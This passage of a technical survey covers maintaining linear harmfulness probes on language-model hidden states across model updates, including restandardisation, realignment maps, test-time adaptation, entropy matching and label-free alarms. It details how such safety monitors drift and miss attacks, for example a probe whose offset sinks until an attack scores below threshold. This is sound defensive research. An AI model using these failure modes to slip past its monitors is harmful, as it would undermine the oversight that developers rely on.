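for each dimension j, where m_j and s_j are the mean and standard deviation of that dimension in the training data. Restandardisation replaces m_j and s_j with estimates from the new model and keeps the weights and the threshold. It undoes a constant offset or a change of scale in any dimension, so unlike a new threshold it can improve the ranking.

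The formula uses no labels, but it needs prompts with the same mix of classes as the training data. When Shire and Kim re-estimated the means and spreads on the probe's own training prompts, half of which were harmful, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. When they used traffic with 1% harmful prompts, the rate was 5 to 10 times the target on one dataset and more than 20 times on the other. In eight of nine comparisons, re-estimating on this traffic was worse than leaving the probe unchanged. Using only harmless prompts had the same effect.

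Restandardisation, like re-centring the scores, treats a change in the share of attacks as an offset. In the one-standard-deviation example, if the training prompts were half attacks and the new traffic is almost entirely harmless, every score would rise by about 1.5 and the old threshold would flag about 20% of harmless prompts. The safest way to use restandardisation is therefore to keep the original training prompts and run them through the new model. This can correct for a change in the model but not in its users, as with a threshold reset on stored prompts.

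### Mapping new hidden states back to the old space

Realignment can also correct a rotation, where the new model encodes the same distinction along a different direction. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and looks for a matrix A and a vector c that turn each new hidden state h′ into the old one, h, by minimising

Σ ‖A h′(x) + c − h(x)‖²

over the prompts x. The old probe then reads A h′ + c. Its score is

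W·(A h′ + c) + b = (AᵀW)·h′ + (W·c + b)

so realignment in effect gives the probe new weights, AᵀW, without any labels. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, A has about 17 million entries, far more than a thousand prompts can determine. Shire and Kim tried two ways to limit it. A ridge map adds a penalty on large entries, while a Procrustes map allows only rotations and reflections.

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, task, update and layer. In 105 of these, the probe was not damaged enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the probe in the other 111. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71.

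Recovery far exceeded the required standard on the two tasks where the probes had degraded most. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC, and realignment raised them to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Harmfulness probes also returned to their original level. When Duan paired each new hidden state with the old hidden state of a different prompt, the resulting maps made the probes much worse, so the gains depended on pairing states from the same prompt.

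Duan did not measure the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold, and Shire and Kim found that realignment often leaves it wrong. They tested both maps on their 18 comparisons and nine fine-tuned models, fitting the maps on stored harmless prompts. AUROC met Duan's criteria every time, but the fixed probes had already met them. The false-positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the ridge map and in 13 with the Procrustes map.

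A ridge penalty tends to pull a map's predictions towards the average, which could narrow the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim predicted how much each map would do this, but the prediction failed, so the cause remains unclear. Whatever the cause, a developer who realigns a probe still has to check its false-positive rate, and can then reset the threshold on harmless prompts. Neither study tested realignment followed by a threshold reset on a probe whose ranking had deteriorated, where it would be most useful.

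An alternative is to avoid the model's own coordinates from the start. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, the probe reads the angles between a prompt's hidden state and those of several hundred anchor prompts:

arccos( h(x)·h(a) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(a)‖) )

for each anchor a. Rotating all the hidden states or rescaling them by the same factor leaves these angles unchanged, though adding a constant offset doesn't. A new model needs only one unlabelled pass over the anchors, even if its hidden states have a different length. After fine-tuning and quantisation, these probes held up better than ordinary ones.

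Across unrelated models, the results depended on the task. Probes that predicted whether a mathematical solution would be correct had an AUROC of 0.780 on a model they had not been trained on, about the same as ordinary probes trained with that model's own labels. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred probes reached only 0.52, while probes trained on its own labels reached about 0.79. GPT-OSS-20B therefore still encoded whether its solutions were correct, but unlabeled shared anchors were not enough for the old probe to detect this.

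## How far to update, and when updates do damage

Even with a useful training signal, an update can be too small to matter or so large that the probe fits chance features of the last few inputs. The right size depends on how noisy the signal is. A method that keeps its updates from one input to the next can also accumulate errors.

### Gradient steps as a filter

*A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (Wakayama, 2026) analyses a model that takes a few gradient steps on labelled examples in its prompt before it answers a new query. The residual is the difference between an example's label and the model's prediction. For small updates, predictions change almost linearly with the weights, so the residuals split into independent patterns across the examples, called eigen-directions. Each direction has a strength λ, which measures how much a gradient step changes the predictions along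 it.

Every step removes a fraction ρλ of the residual that remains in a direction, where ρ is a scaled step size. After T steps, the updates have fitted a fraction

1 − (1 − ρλ)^T

of the original residual. With ρ = 0.5 and T = 4, this is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94 for a strong direction with λ = 1, and 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.19 for a weak one with λ = 0.1. A few steps therefore act as a filter that fits strong directions first and leaves weak ones mostly alone.

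For a linear probe, these strengths depend on the dot products between hidden states. Hidden states have a large shared component, so the first few steps would probably fit whatever moves all the scores up or down together. Fitting finer distinctions between hidden states would take more steps.

Noise in the labels makes it a mistake to fit a residual completely, because the update then fits the noise too. Under a Gaussian model, the ideal fraction is

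λ / (λ + λ*)

where λ* is the ratio of noise to signal. The table applies Wakayama's formulas to the strong direction, with ρ = 0.5 and a true correction whose variance is 1. Errors are expected squared errors.

| Variance of the noise | Ideal fraction | Error without updates | Error after 1 step | Error after 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
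| 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 3.52 |

Updating helps in a direction only if it fits less than twice the ideal fraction for that direction. In the last row, even one step fits too much. No single number of steps suits every direction. With a noise variance of 0.1, the ideal fraction for the weak direction is 0.50, but four steps fit only 0.19.

The fitted directions also have to matter for the query. An update that closely fits a pattern in the examples doesn't improve the answer if the query doesn't share that pattern. When Wakayama chose which attention heads to update, the heads that best captured the variation among the examples often improved the fit to those examples without improving the answer. Choosing heads by their effect on the query worked more reliably. A probe could go wrong in the same way by fitting the topic of the current problem when the next decision depends on whether the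 answer is correct.

Wakayama tested choosing the number of update steps for each prompt on distilgpt2, a small language model, using 2,000 artificial tasks. Each prompt contained ten pairs of digits in which the second digit was the first plus a hidden shift, wrapping around after 9. In the noisy tasks, each answer had a 55% chance of being replaced by a random digit. The mean squared error was 0.0747 without updates, 0.0734 with eight steps on every prompt, and 0.0719 when the number of steps was chosen for each prompt.

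The method chooses the number of steps by calculating, for each option from 0 to 30, how probable the residuals would be if that option gave the right amount of fitting. It then uses the option that makes the residuals most probable. It tended to choose fewer steps for noisy prompts, as the theory predicts. The gains were statistically significant but small, at about 2% with the fixed number of steps and 4% with the chosen number.

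### When the labels are guesses

Wakayama's theory allows for noisy labels but assumes they are right on average, so that errors cancel as examples accumulate. Pseudo-labels are usually wrong in a consistent direction, so the theory applies to label-free updates only by analogy. Wakayama leaves pseudo-labels and entropy minimisation to future work.

Suppose the scores along the strong direction should rise by 1, but the pseudo-labels are too low by 1.5. The residual is then −0.5. Four steps lower the scores by 0.47, so the error grows from 1 to 1.47, and further steps bring it closer to 1.5.

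Choosing the number of steps from the data would not prevent this, because consistently wrong pseudo-labels look like clean labels and would probably lead to more steps. ORCA takes one gradient step per reasoning step, so the amount of updating depends on the length of the trace, not the quality of the signal. However, its savings hardly changed over a hundredfold range of step sizes.

### Small modules updated without labels

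Researchers have updated other small modules during use without labels. Their results are indirect evidence about probes, because these modules change what a language model writes, whereas a probe only reads its hidden states.

*SLOT* (2025) describes a method that learns one vector, δ, for each prompt and adds it to the model's final hidden state at every token. The method fits δ in about three gradient steps, which make the prompt's own words more probable. The model then writes its answer with δ added, after which the method discards δ. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 66.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 51.2% to 54.2% for the older Qwen-7B. On a set of Chinese exam questions, Qwen-7B gained 4.2 percentage points in science subjects but lost 1.2 in the humanities.

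Part of the larger gain may have little to do with the content of each problem. Qwen2.5-7B often ignored the required answer format, and the updates improved its formatting along with its accuracy. They also made the model more likely to produce words such as "think" and less likely to end the text, which tends to lengthen the reasoning.

The same technique would do less for a linear probe, because adding δ to every hidden state adds W·δ to every logit, which only changes the offset b for that input.

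In *Model Whisper*, Kang, Shi and Chen (2025) put 20 vectors in front of the input and trained them to minimise the entropy of the model's output. They trained on the whole unlabelled test set for 20 passes, then used the same vectors for every problem. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 51.0% to 74.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but fell from 50.6% to 49.4% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Kang, Shi and Chen used a step size 200 times smaller for Llama than for Qwen, because the step size that worked for Qwen made Llama's entropy collapse within the first few steps. Llama's lack of improvement may therefore be partly due to very small updates. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors chosen on MATH-500 also raised accuracy on another competition set from 42.5% to 62.5%. This suggests that the vectors changed how the model answers in general, more than they adapted it to particular data.

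The clearest evidence on step size comes from Xu, Chen and Yin (2026), *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*. They updated small LoRA matrices to make each prompt more probable, and reset them before the next prompt. One version used the same step size everywhere. The other used a small network to set the step size for each layer and gradient step based on the prompt. The table shows the average loss per token on the correct answers, where lower is better.

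| Gradient steps | Llama-3.3-70B, fixed step size | Llama-3.3-70B, layer-wise | Qwen3-32B, fixed step size | Qwen3-32B, layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 1.66 | 2.18 | 2.11 |
| 2 | 5.85 | 1.67 | 2.18 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 11.50 | 1.70 | 2.17 | 1.89 |

The fixed step size ruined Llama's answers after the second step and barely affected Qwen. The layer-wise version was stable on both models, and on Llama all of its gain came from the first step. The network usually made the first step large and later steps much smaller.

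However, the layer-wise version still needs labels before deployment. Xu and colleagues trained the network on about 30,000 examples with correct answers for each pair of model and dataset, much as ORCA's outer loop uses labelled traces. The layer-wise version also didn't always help. On open-ended factual questions, the overlap between a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers and the reference answers fell from 0.277 to 0.251 after five steps. With the fixed step size, it fell to 0.029.

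The sudden failure may come from overshooting. In the filter formula, if ρλ exceeds 2, each step overshoots so far that the residual grows. With ρ = 0.5 and λ = 5, every step multiplies the residual by −1.5, so after five steps it is 7.6 times its original size. The loss in this experiment isn't quadratic, and Xu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would explain why a step size that is harmless on one model is destructive on another.

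A probe's step size has the same problem, because an update's effect grows with the squared length of the hidden state. Two of the lengths that Shin measured differ by a factor of about 20, so the same step size could have nearly 400 times the effect. The sigmoid keeps a probe's score between 0 and 1, but with an entropy or squared-error loss, one oversized step can push the score so close to either end that later gradients almost vanish and the probe stops responding to updates.

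### Damage that builds up along a stream

If a probe's weights are not reset after each input, mistakes can build on each other. No study described here keeps a language-model probe's updated weights from one input to the next, and the evidence on lasting damage comes mainly from image classifiers.

Updating on an ordinary run of traffic could make a probe miss attacks. Suppose a probe updates only its offset b, by entropy minimisation with a step size of 0.01, and then receives 1,000 harmless prompts in a row. Each prompt would have a logit of −2 under the original probe, so each update lowers b and pushes later scores towards harmless. The first update lowers b by about 0.002, and after 1,000 prompts b has fallen by about 1.5. An attack that would have scored 0.73 at the start now scores 0.38, below a threshold of 0.5.

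The probe has made no mistakes on the 1,000 prompts. The damage comes from a stream in which one class dominates for a long time. It is also a form of forgetting, because the probe no longer detects an attack that it could detect before. Updating W as well would usually make the drop larger, since hidden states from one layer point in similar directions.

If this continues, a classifier can end up assigning every input to one class. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) shows that this can happen even without a distribution shift. In its example, two equally common classes have inputs centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is at 0, where the classifier is about 84% accurate. Many inputs lie near that boundary, so the classifier's predictions for them are uncertain. Moving the boundary far to one side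 makes every prediction confident and lowers the average entropy, but accuracy falls to 50%.

Researchers first saw these failures in image classifiers. Wakayama cites image experiments from 2022 in which changing shifts and small batches made adaptation less stable. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes later cases in which accuracy fell almost to zero, often without visible warning.

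### Resets and filters

Resetting after each input keeps damage from accumulating but reduces the benefit of updating. Kang, Shi and Chen measured this reduction for their input vectors on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Vectors fitted to the whole test set raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 39.4% to 68.4%. Vectors fitted separately to each problem and then discarded raised it to 43.4%. The gap may be smaller for ORCA, whose updates aren't meant to capture what separate problems have in common.

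A compromise is to carry updates over but return to the original weights when something looks wrong. Bar and colleagues describe an earlier method that resets a classifier when its average entropy becomes too small, which can be a sign of collapse. Another earlier method skips updates on inputs with high entropy, because the classifier is more often wrong about them.

Both rules rely on the classifier's confidence, so they are weak against confident errors. In the stream of harmless prompts, every input has fairly low entropy, so a filter against uncertain inputs might let all 1,000 updates through. A reset rule would work only if its limit were strict enough for the gradual fall in entropy to trigger a reset.

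### Updating only when a trigger fires

A method can also leave the weights unchanged until a separate signal triggers an update. *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (Shen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this on stories that Qwen3-4B wrote from toxic opening lines. Its method, CAP-TTA, scores the text with three trained toxicity classifiers after every 128 tokens. If the average score is above a threshold, CAP-TTA takes ten gradient steps on small LoRA matrices to make a stored set of safe texts more likely. It resets the matrices at the start of each session.

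The trigger detects toxic output, not distribution shift. In a separate analysis, Shen and colleagues used the model's internal representations to distinguish toxic prompts from ordinary writing prompts, with an AUROC of about 0.99, but this detector doesn't trigger updates. The distinction matters because a shift may be harmless, and harmful output can appear without a shift.

| Method | Segments followed by an update | Bias score (lower is better) |
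|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0% | 0.452 |
| CAP-TTA with its trigger | 26% | 0.443 |
| CAP-TTA, updating after every segment | 100% | 0.456 |
| Ordinary gradient descent with a trigger | 26% | 0.460 |
| AdamW, a common optimiser, with a trigger | 29% | 0.468 |

This is weak evidence that triggers help. The differences are small compared with the standard deviation of the scores, about 0.18, and don't follow a clear pattern. Lowering the threshold so that 49% of segments triggered an update gave a bias score of 0.469, while a different setting that updated after 78% of segments gave 0.437. Human raters judged 2 of 20 CAP-TTA stories biased, compared with 3 of 20 from the unchanged model.

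CAP-TTA also limits the size of its updates. Before deployment, it estimates how sensitive the model's output is to each adjustable weight. When it updates, it takes smaller steps on the more sensitive weights. This may explain why it did better than the two standard optimisers with a similar trigger, though their step sizes and batches also differed. An update took 0.8 seconds, compared with more than 5 for the standard optimisers.

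A probe would need a trigger that doesn't depend on its own score. If a carried-over offset has drifted so low that attacks score as harmless, a rule that updates after high scores won't trigger an update. Leong's monitor for score distributions could serve as a trigger if a frozen copy of the probe supplied the scores. Its alarm is delayed, so an update would miss the first part of the new traffic. The alarm also doesn't show whether an update would help. CAP-TTA learns from a store of safe texts, but a probe with no labels still needs a source for its training target.

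### Matching the original entropy

Bar and colleagues' method, POEM, records the distribution of a classifier's entropies on unlabelled data from before the shift. During use, it tries to restore that distribution instead of making entropy as low as possible.

Let F_s be the share of original inputs with entropy below a given value, and F_t the same share for the new inputs. If a new input has entropy Z, its target is

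Z̃ = F_s⁻¹(F_t(Z))

An input with the median entropy of the new data gets the median entropy of the original data as its target. The loss is ½(Z − Z̃)². For a linear probe, a gradient step adds

η(Z − Z̃)·z·p(1 − p)·h

to the weights, which is the earlier entropy step multiplied by Z − Z̃. If the probe is less confident than it was originally, the step raises its confidence. If the probe has become too confident, the sign reverses and the step pulls its scores back towards 0.5. In the stream of harmless prompts, that reversal could limit the drift that entropy minimisation causes.

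In the example with two classes, entropy matching leaves the boundary near 0 when there is no shift. If every input moves up by 1, the unadapted classifier's accuracy falls from about 84% to 74%. Entropy matching moves the boundary with the inputs and restores the original accuracy, while entropy minimisation still makes the classifier predict only one class. In experiments on image classifiers, Bar and colleagues report that entropy matching improved accuracy under shift, often beyond what entropy minimisation achieved, and did not reduce accuracy when the data stayed the same.

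F_t is unknown during use, so the method estimates the correction from a series of bets, like those in Lee and colleagues' stopping method. For each input, it computes u = F_s(Z), which is uniform between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed. It then multiplies its evidence of a shift by 1 + ε(u − 0.5), where ε is a stake between −2 and 2 based on earlier inputs.

The detection delay depends on the size of the shift. Suppose ε is already 1 and each new input has higher entropy than 80% of the original ones. The evidence then grows by a factor of 1.3 per input and passes 100 after 18 inputs. If each input exceeds only 60% of the original ones, it takes 49 inputs. In practice, detection takes longer because the method needs time to raise ε. The bets respond to the average of u, so the method can miss a shift that makes some inputs more certain and others less certain by the same amount.

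Bar and colleagues assume that a shift changes the inputs but not the relation between each transformed input and its label. Entropy, like other label-free signals, can't show when this assumption fails. A probe with its predictions reversed could still match the original entropy distribution perfectly.

A change in the share of attacks can also cause a wrong update. If a probe is usually less certain about attacks than about harmless prompts, a smaller share of attacks lowers the average entropy. The method would treat this as a shift and make the probe less confident, although its scores were fine. Harder inputs would cause the opposite mistake, making the probe more confident where uncertainty is justified.

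### Alarms without labels

None of these safeguards guarantees that an adapted classifier still works. Schirmer and colleagues therefore monitor its error rate and raise an alarm when it has probably become too high. They don't need labels for the new data, but they use 1,000 labelled examples from before the shift.

Their method flags predictions whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. On the old examples, it measures how often a flagged prediction is nevertheless correct. It then estimates a lower bound on the new error rate:

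error rate ≥ share of new predictions flagged − share of old predictions flagged but correct

Suppose the method flagged 15% of the old predictions, and 7% of all old predictions were flagged but correct. If it now flags 40%, the error rate is at least 33% (40% minus 7%). The full method also subtracts a margin for sampling error from this figure. It raises an alarm when the result exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.

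The bound holds if flagged but correct predictions haven't become more common, or if unflagged errors offset any increase. Nobody can check this without labels from the new data. It held in most experiments, with some brief violations early in a stream. The method also resets its uncertainty threshold after each update by running the adapted model on the stored labelled examples. Without this step, entropy minimisation would make the model more confident, and the monitor would miss its errors.

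On severely corrupted images, the alarm went off within 25 batches for all four adaptation methods tested. It stayed silent on unshifted images and on satellite photographs where the error rate rose but remained within the tolerance. The researchers also deliberately made Tent collapse by using a very large step size. The classifier soon assigned every image to one class, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards.

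The delay could be much longer after a period of good performance, because the monitor tracks the average error rate since the start of the stream. Suppose the original error rate was 10% and the tolerance is 5 points. If a classifier stays at 10% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 50%, the running average doesn't pass 15% until 143 batches later. The delay would be at least this long even if the errors were known exactly. Restarting the average at regular intervals would shorten the delay, but would require a correction for the repeated tests.

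Schirmer and colleagues found that when an adaptation method changed only a classifier's last layer, the bound became too loose and the alarm missed severe shifts. They attribute this to such methods rescaling the last layer's weights at every update, which makes all predictions look similarly uncertain at first. Measuring each image's distance from the nearest class in feature space gave a tighter bound. This failure is especially relevant to probes. A probe update needn't involve that rescaling, so the problem might not occur, but a developer would have to test the monitor on the probe itself.

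The alarm can also miss a probe that is confidently wrong. If few predictions are uncertain, the lower bound on the error rate is close to zero, which is still correct but gives no warning. A small sample of labelled traffic would expose such errors.
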